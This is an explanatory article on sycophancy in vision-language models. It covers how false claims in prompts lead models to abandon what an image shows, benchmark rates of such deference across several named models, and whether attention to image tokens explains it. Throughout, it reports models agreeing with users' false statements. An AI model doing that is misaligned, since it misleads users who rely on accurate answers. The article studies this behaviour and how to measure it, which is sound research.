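# Misleading text and attention to the image in vision-language models

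## How a vision-language model reads an image and a user's claim

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images (or video) as input and answers in text. It can name or count the objects in a photograph, or read a sign in it. It also fairly often agrees with a user who describes the photograph wrongly. A false claim here means a statement in the prompt that contradicts what the image shows, and deference means giving the answer that the false claim asserts instead of the one the image supports. Many papers call this sycophancy. *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from other hallucination because it arises when a model adopts an assumption that the user has put into the prompt. If a photograph shows one pineapple and the user says there are two, the answer "two" is deference, while any other wrong answer, such as "three",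 is an ordinary mistake.

One explanation for deference is that the false words draw the model's attention away from the image. Attention has a precise meaning in these models, which the pineapple photograph will illustrate.

### From the photograph to image tokens

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model with a simple design made up of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. Many later models keep these parts.

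The vision encoder divides the photograph into a grid of square patches and produces one vector (a list of numbers) for each patch. The projector then converts these vectors to the length the language model requires, using H = W·Z, where Z is the encoder's vectors, W is a learned matrix and H is the converted vectors. Each vector in H is an image token, which the language model processes alongside the tokens that stand for words. According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, the next version, produces 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and the projector converts each one to 5,120 numbers. The pineapple might cover fifty of the patches. The fact that there is only one pineapple may not be in any single token, so the language model may have to infer it from many of them.

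Liu and colleagues first trained only the projector, on 595,000 captioned images, and then trained it together with the language model on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) attributes most of LLaVA's multimodal behaviour to the second stage rather than to the architecture. The language model had learned to continue text before it received any images.

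Newer models vary the design. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projector that merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one image token. The model also takes visual features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the language model's vectors in its first three layers. In Qwen3-VL, this brings image information into the language model at more than one point without lengthening the sequence. IBM's Granite models do something similar, according to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026).

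### Self-attention

The image tokens and the word tokens now form one sequence. For the pineapple it might run: 576 image tokens, then the words "There are two pineapples. How many pineapples are in the picture?" The language model has to predict the token that comes next, and it does so from the vector at the last position. That vector starts out holding nothing about the photograph. Whatever it comes to hold, it collects from other positions through self-attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined as:

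Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are these vectors stacked into matrices, and d is the length of a query or key. To update one token, the model takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token it may read. It divides each product by √d, because large products would push the softmax into a range where training barely moves it. The softmax then turns the resulting scores s into positive fractions that sum to 1:

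aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

Each attention weight aⱼ is the fraction of a token's attention that goes to token j. The output is the average of the value vectors, weighted by these fractions.

Suppose the last position could read only three tokens: an image token on the pineapple with a score of 2, the word "two" with a score of 1, and the word "the" with a score of 0. The image token then gets a weight of 0.67 and "two" gets 0.24. If the score of "two" rises to 3, its weight becomes 0.71 and the image token's weight falls to 0.26, although the image token's own score has not changed. Words could draw attention away from an image in this way because the weights sum to 1, so one token's weight can rise only if the combined weight of the others falls.

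A real model does this many times. Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. Vaswani and colleagues used six layers with eight heads each. Current vision-language models have dozens of layers, typically with dozens of heads in each, so one prompt yields hundreds of different weights between the last position and the same image token. Researchers have to decide how to combine these weights to get a single number for "attention to the image". One such number is the visual share, the summed weight on all image tokens as a fraction of a stated total.

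Information can also travel indirectly across layers. After each round of attention, the model adds the output to the token's vector and passes the result through a small network. The vector for "pineapples" can therefore receive the count from the image tokens in an early layer, and the last position can receive it from that vector in a later one. This means the last position may contain information from the image even when its attention weights on the image tokens are low.

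Finally, a causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The model sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. If the image comes first in the prompt, the user's claim therefore cannot change the image tokens. It can change only what later tokens take from them and how the model uses that information. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) used this property to save computation by encoding each image once and reusing the result for every question and document they paired with it. The image does not have to come first, though. When Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA, they randomly placed the image before or after the first question.

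After the last layer, a linear transformation and another softmax convert the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In the pineapple example, the model defers to the user's claim when it gives "two" a higher probability than "one".

### Three ways of putting a false claim to a model

The simplest test puts the claim inside the question. Zhao and colleagues took existing questions and added a misleading clause ("Is there a dog in the image? It seems like there isn't.") or built the error into the wording, as in "Why are there five ducks in the image?" for a picture of six. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests the case most similar to the pineapple example. In its opening example, a model correctly counts three waterlilies when asked how many there are, but describes four when the prompt reads "Describe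 the four waterlilies". When images showed two to four objects and the prompt overstated the number, three open models gave the false number in roughly 20–40% of cases, mostly when the prompt was off by one. With more than four objects, the share approached 80–90%, however large the overstatement. Calling one pineapple two thus combines a small count, which makes a model more likely to follow the image, with the smallest possible error, which makes it more likely to repeat the claim.

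A different kind of test, used in the MM-SY benchmark from *Have the VLMs Lost Confidence?* (2024), introduces the claim only in a second turn. The user first asks a neutral question, the model answers "one", and the user then objects that there are two. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) explains that a reversal cannot be measured in a single turn, because there is no earlier answer for the model to reverse. The model's first answer also stays in the sequence, so the last position can attend to both the model's "one" and the user's "two".

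This test needs a first answer that was correct. Suppose the image shows one pineapple and the model first answers "three". If the user then says there is one and the model changes its answer to "one", it has rightly deferred to the user. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, which studies text-only models, point out that a single rate of changed answers does not distinguish such corrections from capitulation. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), also on text, therefore splits the items by whether the first answer was correct. It measures giving up a correct answer without new information separately from correcting a wrong one on good evidence. If the model's first answer already matched the user's claim, its agreement is not evidence of deference.

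Requiring a correct first answer has drawbacks. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) kept only the items that each model first answered correctly, between 46% and 67% of the total. The models therefore faced partly different questions, and only 127 of the 462 items were common to all five. A correct first answer also doesn't guarantee that the model read the image well. One of the four datasets consists of yes/no questions about pathology slides, where a guess is right half the time, and the models abandoned their correct answers most often on that dataset.

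In the remaining format, the claim appears in an attached document, such as a caption or a retrieved web page, and the user asserts nothing. Basavaraj and Chandel took true captions and replaced the word that answers the question with a similar but wrong one. Four open models then abandoned 34.8% to 71.4% of the answers they had got right with the true caption. Gemini 3.8 Flash, tested on 500 of the 2,000 items, followed the false text in 33.8% of its answers. These figures probably overstate deference somewhat, because the models had a correct caption when they gave the original answer, so the image may have contributed little to it. Basavaraj and Chandel also paired each item with its reverse (a picture of A with text B, and a picture of B with text A). In 28–41% of pairs, a model named the same thing both times, which suggests a preference for that answer whether it came from the image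 or the text.

The wording of misleading text can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) paired pictures of absurd scenes with false sentences describing what common sense would expect instead. GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% with these sentences, and its score was already low, at 26.3%, without any text. When a different model wrote the false sentences for a subset of 100 pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0%. Lai and Huang designed the test to be adversarial, so its scores are weak evidence of how often models defer to misleading text in ordinary use.

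### How common deference is

The best recent figures come from Islam and colleagues, who tested five models on clock faces, pathology slides, mathematical figures and questions about stereotypes. They gave the models a false answer in five wordings, ranging from a flat statement to appeals to authority or popular opinion. The table gives the percentage of items a model first answered correctly but for which its final answer was the false one.

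| Model | In the question: flat statement | In the question: mean of five wordings | Second turn: flat statement | Second turn: mean of five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 58.4 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 78.9 | 43.4 | 68.1 | 44.0 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 60.4 | 40.1 | 60.4 | 51.2 |
| Grok-4.2-Reasoning | 52.7 | 36.9 | 31.3 | 10.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 30.8 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 23.6 |

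The bare assertion worked better than most forms of social pressure. Moving the claim to a second turn cut Grok's mean rate by more than two thirds and raised Claude's by eleven points, so results from one format do not hold for the other.

*V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) covered more models with a benchmark of 4,026 items at three levels. Level 1 shows an atypical picture and asks a neutral question. Level 2 shows an ordinary picture and puts a false premise in the prompt. Level 3 combines an atypical picture with a false claim that matches what one would normally expect. Each answer is classed as correct, as the wrong answer the item is designed to elicit, or as some other error. The robustness score is 2AR/(A + R), where A is accuracy and R is the share of answers that avoid the elicited wrong answer, so a model loses more for giving that answer than for making an unrelated mistake.

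At Level 2, the twelve models' accuracy ranged from 46% to 85% on multiple-choice questions and from 40% to 78% on open-ended ones. Deference can therefore account for at most 15–54% of the multiple-choice answers. Some of the errors may be plain misreadings, which V-FAT cannot rule out because it includes no neutral questions about the Level 2 pictures. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 74% at 7 billion parameters to 85% at 72 billion. Letting Qwen3-VL reason at length before answering lowered its accuracy by about three points. GPT-5.1 did better at Level 2 than at Level 1, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its reliance on explicit instructions. It seems at least as likely that the ordinary pictures used at Level 2 are easier.

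### The attention hypothesis as three claims

The idea that false words draw attention away from the image, and that the model defers for that reason, contains three claims that can be true or false separately:

1. A false claim lowers attention to the image.
2. Lower attention to the image goes with deference.
3. Lower attention to the image causes deference.

A test of whether a false claim lowers attention to the image needs a matched control, a prompt that differs from the misleading one only in whether its claim is true, such as "there is one pineapple" compared with "there are two pineapples". Comparing the misleading prompt with a bare question would not be enough, because any added sentence gives the model more tokens to process.

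Testing whether low attention to the image goes with deference to the user's claim requires comparing answers to misleading prompts with one another. The two could go together even if false claims raised attention on average, as long as the model deferred on the items where attention stayed lowest. A false claim could also lower attention by the same amount on every item, and the drop would then not distinguish the answers that defer from the rest.

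It is harder to show that low attention to the image causes deference. A small or blurred pineapple might attract little attention and also leave the model unsure of the count, and that uncertainty could make it defer. In the waterlily experiments, models did tend to copy the false number more when they were less confident of the true one, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.46 in two models and 0.1 in another. Attention weights also leave out what the value vectors contain and what later layers do with them, so a model could attend strongly to the image and still answer "two". Basavaraj and Chandel, who recorded both attention and answers, treat attention only as a correlate. To show causation, a researcher has to change the attention while keeping the prompt and the image fixed, and see whether the answer changes.

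## Ways of measuring attention to the image

There are several ways to turn the attention weights on the image tokens into a single number, and the choice of measure can change whether the image or the text appears to dominate a prompt.

### Three measures

The simplest measure adds up the weights on all image tokens. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, average this sum over the model's L layers and H heads:

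visual share of all attention = (1/LH) Σₗ Σₕ Σⱼ aₗₕⱼ, where j runs over the image tokens

They compute the same quantity for the question, the formatting markers and every other part of the prompt, and the shares of all the parts add up to 1.

Basavaraj and Chandel use a smaller total. If A_image is the summed weight on the image tokens and A_text is the summed weight on the text tokens that follow the image, their measure is:

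visual share of image plus later text = A_image / (A_image + A_text)

They leave out the tokens before the image because these often act as attention sinks, which receive much attention but carry little relevant information.

The per-token ratio also takes account of how many tokens of each kind there are. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, define it as:

per-token ratio = (A_text / N_text) / (A_image / N_image)

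N is the number of tokens. A value above 1 means that the average text token receives more attention than the average image token.

Suppose the last position gives 0.36 of its attention to 576 image tokens, 0.24 to 64 question tokens and 0.40 to a marker token at the start of the sequence. The image then gets 36% of all attention and 60% of the attention that goes to image and question tokens. But the average image token gets 0.36/576 = 0.000625, while the average question token gets 0.24/64 = 0.00375, six times as much.

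The per-token ratio is hard to compare across models because it depends on how many tokens each model uses for the image. If the projector merged every four image tokens into one and the image kept its 0.36 share of the attention, the ratio would fall from 6 to 1.5. The ratio also depends on which tokens a study counts as text. If the opening token were included, text would have 0.64 of the attention over 65 tokens, and the ratio would be almost 16.

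### Tokens, layers and positions

Opening and system tokens matter because they can take most of the attention. In *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that the system prompt, a fixed set of instructions at the start, took 85% of the attention in the deeper layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) sets attention to the opening token to zero. Gupta and colleagues keep such tokens in the total but subtract each part's mean share, taken over all steps and samples, so that only the changes remain. In their example from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the opening token took about 0.3 of the attention. When they blocked all attention to it, the model's accuracy at naming a fruit rose from 64.9% to 71.1%, so the model evidently did not need that attention.

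However, reporting only a measure that leaves these tokens out can hide a drop in attention to the image. If attention to the opening token in the example rose from 0.40 to 0.70, and the image and the question each lost half of their attention, the image would still have 60% of image-plus-text attention.

Attention to the image also varies a great deal between layers. According to *MINT* (2025), attention goes mostly to the image in the first layer and mostly to the question in the second, and a sink appears in the third. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* (2026) reports that the image's share drops sharply in deeper layers when a model answers questions about a picture, but stays high when it generates one. Wu and colleagues therefore give separate figures for the first two, middle two and last two layers. *COOCo* averages over all layers. Basavaraj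 and Chandel report every layer, which is the safest choice because an average can hide a fall in the layers that matter if attention rises in others.

Gupta and colleagues checked for this problem in two 7-billion-parameter models by splitting the layers into early, middle and late groups. When the models named a fruit in the image, attention to the image rose in all three groups, most sharply in the later ones. Their prompts contained no false claims, so a false claim could still raise attention to the image at some depths and lower it at others.

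Studies also measure attention weights at different token positions. Basavaraj and Chandel use the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces the first token of its answer. Chen et al. and Wu et al. use every token of the answer. The last prompt token is the right position if the answer is one word. But if the model answers "There are two pineapples", it produces only "There" from that token, and the weights most relevant to the count come from a later step. Basavaraj and Chandel mostly avoid this problem by asking for a single word or phrase.

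### How the share changes during an answer

Gupta and colleagues measured how much these later steps differ. They showed four open models a photograph of a fruit with an unrelated arithmetic puzzle, and asked them to name the fruit and then give the puzzle's answer in a fixed format. The models were LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion. A model needs the image to name the fruit but not to solve the puzzle.

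The image's share of attention peaked when the models named the fruit and dropped when they gave the number. It rose by 0.030 to 0.063 of all attention, depending on the model, between the introductory words ("The fruit in the image is") and the fruit's name. It stayed high for one step after the name, because the name was then the model's newest input. When the researchers asked for the number before the fruit, the peak moved to the end of the answer. When the models answered two questions about a chart, attention to the image rose once for each answer.

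Attention to the model's own earlier words grew throughout the answer. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025) found a related decline in the image's influence as descriptions by the model InstructBLIP became longer. They traced each token's contribution through all the layers because they consider raw weights from single layers unreliable.

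Averaging attention to the image over a whole answer can mislead. Suppose a model answers "One" to a neutral question and "You're right, there are two pineapples in the picture" to a misleading one. The longer answer would probably have the lower average, even if the model attended to the image equally at the word that gives the count. It is better to compare attention under the two prompts at that word, or at the last prompt token if the answer is a single word.

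### Dilution and the matched control

Suppose the user adds a 24-token claim to the example, and the claim receives 0.10 of the attention, with the attention to everything else reduced proportionally. The measures change as follows.

| Measure | Without the claim | With the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Image's share of all attention | 0.36 | 0.324 |
| Image's share of image plus later text | 60% | 51% |
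| Image's total divided by the question's total | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Per-token ratio, text to image | 6.0 | 6.4 |

It would be easy to read the top two rows as evidence that the claim drew the model away from the image. In fact they follow from the softmax. Before the claim arrives, the weight of image token j is exp(sⱼ)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(s) over all tokens. The claim adds its own terms to this denominator. If these sum to C, then:

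new aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (Z + C) = old aⱼ × (1 − c), where c = C / (Z + C)

Here c is the attention that the claim receives. With c = 0.10, every existing weight falls by a tenth, although no existing score has changed. The formula does not include whether the claim is true, so a true claim with the same scores causes the same fall. Dilution is this fall in every existing token's weight when tokens are added to the prompt, whatever their content. In the example, the fall is 0.036, which is within the range of the rises that Gupta and colleagues measured at the fruit's name.

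In the example, the image-to-question ratio stays at 1.5 because both totals shrink by the same factor, but dilution guarantees this only within a single head. Suppose the averages come from two heads, one with 0.60 on the image and 0.20 on the question, the other with 0.12 and 0.28. If the claim receives 0.20 in the first head and nothing in the second, its average is still 0.10. But the image's average falls to 0.30 and the question's to 0.22, so dilution alone lowers the ratio to 1.36. In later layers the scores can also change, because the vector at the last position already contains some information from the claim.

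To study what they call attention dilution, Wu and colleagues kept the text fixed and repeated the non-text tokens five and ten times. The per-token ratio in the last two layers rose from 1.16 to 6.73 and then 8.70 in an audio model, and from 0.20 to 0.69 and then 1.35 in a model that reads graphs. Within one head, copies with the same scores as the originals would leave the ratio unchanged, so either the model gave the repeated tokens lower scores, or the rise came from averaging over heads that divide their attention differently. In either case, the experiment shows that a model can shift towards text dominance without any change in the content of its input.

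Because of dilution, a bare question cannot serve as the matched control. The control needs a claim of the same token length, in the same place, with the same wording apart from the disputed word. The image and question must be identical, as must the model's first answer if the claim comes in a second turn. The researcher must also read the attention weights at the same position. The control should not equalise the attention that the claim attracts, because a false claim may attract more than a true one, which is one way it could draw attention away from the image.

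Basavaraj and Chandel come close to this design, since their true and false captions differ in a single word. They measure the difference in attention between the two captions at each layer. The two words may also differ in how rare they are or how many tokens they are split into. The reversed pairs of items could control for this. In such a pair, each word is true of one picture and false of the other, so averaging over both pictures would cancel any effect of the word itself.

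### Why a weight is not a measure of use

Even with a matched control, a fall in the visual share would not prove that the model used the image less. Attention multiplies each weight by a value vector, and these vectors differ in length. A head's output is the sum Σⱼ αⱼ f(xⱼ), where αⱼ is the weight and f(xⱼ) is the value vector after the head's final transformation. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) proposes measuring the length of αⱼ f(xⱼ) instead of αⱼ alone. In BERT, an older language model, the marker that separates passages received very large weights but contributed little, because its vectors tended to be shortest where its weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69).

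Conversely, an image with a low visual share could contribute a lot to the output if its vectors are long. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which contributes twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. Length is also an incomplete measure, because long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel out.

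The other difficulty is that information from the image can reach the last position indirectly, through text tokens. If the last position gets the count from the vector for "pineapples", studies that record weights at the last position class this as attention to text.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Well before vision-language models became common, researchers disagreed about what attention weights reveal. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested this mainly on recurrent networks that read a text word by word and then apply a single layer of attention.

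Neither expectation held up well. The weights correlated only modestly with importance scores based on gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word. The average correlation was 0.37 on film reviews from IMDb and 0.20 on news questions from CNN, where 1 is perfect agreement. Jain and Wallace could also replace the weights without changing the output. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste" and an alternative set highlighted "was", yet the model gave the review practically the same score. They concluded that the highlighted word cannot be taken as the reason for the prediction.

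Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights using parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead searched for new weights separately for each text, without using those parameters, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that alternative weights do not make the original ones meaningless, since attention may offer one explanation among several.

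They backed this up with experiments on news and hospital data. On two news datasets, making all the weights equal hardly lowered performance, which suggests that attention contributed little there and that these datasets could not be used to settle the question. They then gave the original model's weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. In predicting diabetes from hospital records, this network had an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.75 with the original model's weights, 0.70 with weights it learned itself and 0.40 with equal weights. They also trained another full model to make the same predictions as the original using different weights. With those weights, the simpler network scored only 0.50 on diabetes. On anaemia records, however, weights produced this way worked as well as the original ones.

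Wiegreffe and Pinter seem right that learned attention weights carry information, and Jain and Wallace seem right that the weights do not identify the cause of an answer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), which reviews the later debate, cites work arguing that the usefulness of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task. The original experiments used one layer of attention over text, so they are weak evidence of how large the problem is in a model that has dozens of layers and also processes an image. But no result on either side justifies treating a lower visual share as proof that the image mattered less.

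### Attention knockout

Attention knockout directly tests whether a model's answer depends on a connection between chosen positions. The researcher sets the attention score for that connection to minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later tokens. This makes its weight zero and increases the remaining weights so that they still sum to 1. The researcher then records how the answer changes.

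Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, blocked attention in about nine neighbouring layers of LLaVA-1.5-13B at a time, using six types of question that the model could answer. Stopping the question tokens from attending to the image in the lowest layers cut the probability of the right answer by about 60% on average. Doing the same around the tenth layer cut it by about 21% in four of the six types. Stopping the last position from attending to the image had a negligible effect in most types, while stopping it from attending to the question cut the probability by up to 30%. In this model, most of the image information needed for the answer seems to have reached the last position through the question tokens.

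Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found a similar route in the much larger InternVL2-76B, which they asked to describe 80 photographs. They blocked some of the model's attention to the image and scored how well the objects in the new description matched those in the original. Even near-perfect descriptions scored only about 0.8. The score was still 0.4 when the generated tokens could not attend to the image. It was 0 when the tokens of the request "describe the image" could not attend to the image, even though the generated tokens still could.

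Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, found a different result when they asked ten models to name the main object in a picture. Image information went directly to the last position and to the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, and almost none went to the question tokens. The task may explain the difference, since Kim and colleagues used the same general question for every picture, while Zhang and colleagues asked about particular objects. A dispute about the number of pineapples is closer to Zhang and colleagues' task. If the information flows the same way there, a study that reads only the last position could miss most of the attention that matters, including any change in how the question and claim tokens attend to the image.

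Kim and colleagues also found that blocking one head at a time reveals little, because other heads can compensate. They blocked many combinations of heads and used linear regression to estimate what each head contributed. A head's contribution did not correlate significantly with its attention to the image, which is a serious problem for any measure that averages over heads. Attention weights were a better guide to which parts of the image mattered. For individual image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correlation between weight and contribution was 0.70.

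Knockout can miss information that has travelled by another path. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), which introduced the method for text, notes that information may already have passed between two positions in earlier layers. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared two versions of knockout at the point where a model names the fruit. Narrow blocking cuts the image off only from the token the model is processing, and total blocking cuts it off from every token after the image. The table gives the percentage of fruits each model named correctly.

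| Model | No blocking | Narrow blocking | Total blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 65.1 | 6.4 | 31.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64.9 | 33.4 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.8 | 36.1 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.3 | 46.7 | 28.5 |

Total blocking during the introductory words did not lower the scores, so the models needed the image mainly when they named the fruit. In the two larger models, total blocking lowered the scores more than narrow blocking did, as expected if other tokens had been passing on information from the image. The scores stayed above zero partly because models guessed common fruits, and partly because the Qwen models sometimes corrected themselves a few words later. The smallest model often took a noun from the puzzle instead and answered, for example, that the fruit was "money". A model that cannot read the image may fall back on words from the text, which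 is at least compatible with the attention hypothesis.

Knockout experiments remove all attention to the image, whereas a false claim might lower it by a tenth. In the worked example, knockout would reduce the image's share of attention from 0.36 to zero and raise the question's share from 0.24 to 0.375, so it also changes attention to the text. Setting weights to zero can also put a model in a state it never encounters in normal use, which is why Kim and colleagues replaced the image's keys and values with averages. Knockout can show that a model depends on a connection, but not how much the answer would change if attention along it fell slightly.

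## How attention divides between image and text without a false claim

Even when a prompt contains nothing false, each text token usually receives more attention than each image token, a pattern known as text dominance. In an early study, *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked a model whether there was a bed in a picture. Text received more than 90% of the attention, although there were more image tokens than text tokens. However, most of the attention went to special tokens that carry little information, not to the question, and the pattern was similar when they replaced the picture with noise or left it out. Later studies, which used other models and measures, often found that the image received a much larger share.

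### The Modality Dominance Index

Wu and colleagues define the Modality Dominance Index (MDI) as the attention per text token divided by the attention per image or video token. To compute it, they first average the attention weights over all heads in the chosen layers and rescale them so that the weights on the prompt's tokens sum to 1.

They tested image models on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that leaves out questions a model could answer from the text alone, and video models on MMBench-Video. The table gives the index and the percentage of attention on the image or video, in the first two, middle two and last two layers.

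| Model | MDI, first | MDI, middle | MDI, last | Image or video share, first | Share, middle | Share, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (images) | 2.26 | 21.12 | 33.10 | 95.1 | 65.2 | 54.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (images) | 1.91 | 8.07 | 15.63 | 82.5 | 40.5 | 28.4 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B (images) | 2.27 | 3.78 | 28.39 | 28.5 | 45.3 | 52.6 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B (video) | 19.14 | 140.10 | 157.53 | 89.1 | 52.6 | 50.9 |

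The image can receive about half of the attention even with an index of 33 because there are so many image tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-7B processed 3,584 image tokens and an average of 119 text tokens per item. Each text token received about 33 times as much attention as each image token, but there were 30 times as many image tokens, so the two totals were close. VideoLLaMA3-7B had about 2,300 video tokens and only 15 text tokens, so the video still received 50.9% of the attention with an index above 150.

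Wu and colleagues conclude that text dominance typically grows with depth, but there are exceptions. In the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, the index peaked in the middle layers, at 55 and 92, and fell to about 25 in the last two layers. For Kimi-VL, Wu and colleagues report an index of 28 in the last two layers, which looks like an error. The attention per token they give for those layers, 0.0070 for text and 0.0025 for the image, implies a ratio of 2.8. The same calculation gives about 8.5 in the first two layers, so text dominance in Kimi-VL probably falls with depth.

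The division also depends on the task and the model's design. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) reports that attention to the image stays low in every layer on most benchmarks, but is much higher in the middle and deep layers when the model has to read text in the picture. *SkyNative* (2026) describes a model for satellite and aerial images that keeps a relatively high share of attention on the image in most intermediate and deep layers, while models with a separate vision encoder lose it quickly. The compared models also split images into different numbers of tokens, so the design may not be the only reason for the difference. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) reports that when a prompt includes worked examples with pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B attends more to the examples' text than to the images in all layers, while other models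 switch between text and images from layer to layer.

### Does the model neglect images that matter?

Text dominance might be sensible if models favoured text only when the image was uninformative. To test this, Wu and colleagues used their index to rank MMMU-Pro items for LLaVA-1.5-7B, split the ranking into five equal groups, and compared accuracy with and without the image.

In the group with the lowest index (0.7 to 1.8), accuracy was 15% with the image and 20% without it. In the group with the highest index (6.0 to 15.6), accuracy was 30% with the image and 10% without it. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the model attends least to the image where the image matters most, but they advise caution because the result comes from one model and one benchmark.

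The image added 20 points in the group where its tokens received the least relative attention, so the model evidently got useful information from it. Low relative attention therefore does not show that the model misallocates its attention. More attention to the image might have helped further, but the test did not vary attention.

The index also depends on question length. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 tokens for every image, so if text as a whole keeps a similar share of attention, a shorter question gets more attention per token and a higher index. Sorting by the index could therefore partly sort by question length, and short questions may also be the hardest to answer without the picture. The groups may also have been very small. All the reported accuracies are multiples of five percentage points, as they would be with 20 items per group. With groups of that size, the 20-point gap would come from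 four answers.

### Scores before the softmax

In *Look on Demand*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 232 school science questions from the ScienceQA dataset. They recorded the attention scores before the softmax as the model produced the first token of its answer. Averaged over layers, the mean score of text tokens was about 2.5 times that of image tokens.

The softmax depends on the differences between scores, not their ratios, so a score ratio of 2.5 does not mean that text received 2.5 times as much attention. If a text token scores 5 and an image token scores 2, the text token gets e³ (about 20) times the weight. If they score 0.5 and 0.2, the ratio is still 2.5, but the text token gets only 1.35 times the weight. Adding 10 to both scores in the first example leaves the weights unchanged but lowers the ratio from 2.5 to 1.25.

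The mean score of the image tokens can also be low even when a few of them receive most of the attention. Suppose 99 image tokens score 0 and one scores 8, while 20 text tokens each score 2. The mean is 0.08 for the image and 2 for the text, but the image gets 95% of the attention.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues also added up the scores and found a higher total for text in most layers of Qwen3-VL-8B. They point out that such totals for another model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, have no clear meaning as probabilities because scores can be negative. The same objection applies to the Qwen3-VL totals. Still, their measurements suggest that the typical image token matches the model's query less well than the typical text token.

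### Image keys outside the language model's range

One proposed reason for the poorer match is that the language model learned its queries and keys from text. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MaLoRA*, argue that image tokens produce keys unlike those the model learned to look for. Since a score is the dot product of a query and a key, image tokens would then score lower whatever the picture showed. They tested part of this argument in four steps:

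1. They gave three models images with questions and extracted the key vectors of the image and text tokens at several layers.
2. They plotted the keys with t-SNE, a method that reduces long vectors to points on a plane while trying to keep neighbours together. Image and text keys formed separate clusters.
3. They measured how far apart the two sets were, mainly with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero when two distributions are identical. For comparison, they also split the image keys into two subsets and measured the distance between those, and did the same for text.
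4. They scaled every key to length 1 and measured the distance between the average image key and the average text key at each layer, which can range from 0 to 2.

Image keys differ from text keys. At the first layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the MMD between image and text keys was 0.94 on the MMBench-EN benchmark, compared with 0.01 between two sets of image keys and 0.02 between two sets of text keys. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, the MMD was 0.57 to 0.76 between image and text keys and at most 0.09 within each kind.

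But keys can lie far apart and still match a query equally well. With the query (1, 0), the keys (1, 5) and (1, −5) both give a dot product of 1. Zheng and colleagues measured distances between keys, not between keys and queries, so their analysis does not show that image tokens score lower. The changes with depth are also hard to reconcile with their explanation. The table compares their MMD values on the MMMU benchmark with Wu and colleagues' index on MMMU-Pro.

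| Model and measure | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, distance between keys | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MDI | 1.91 | 8.07 | 15.63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, distance between keys | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MDI | 2.26 | 21.12 | 33.10 |

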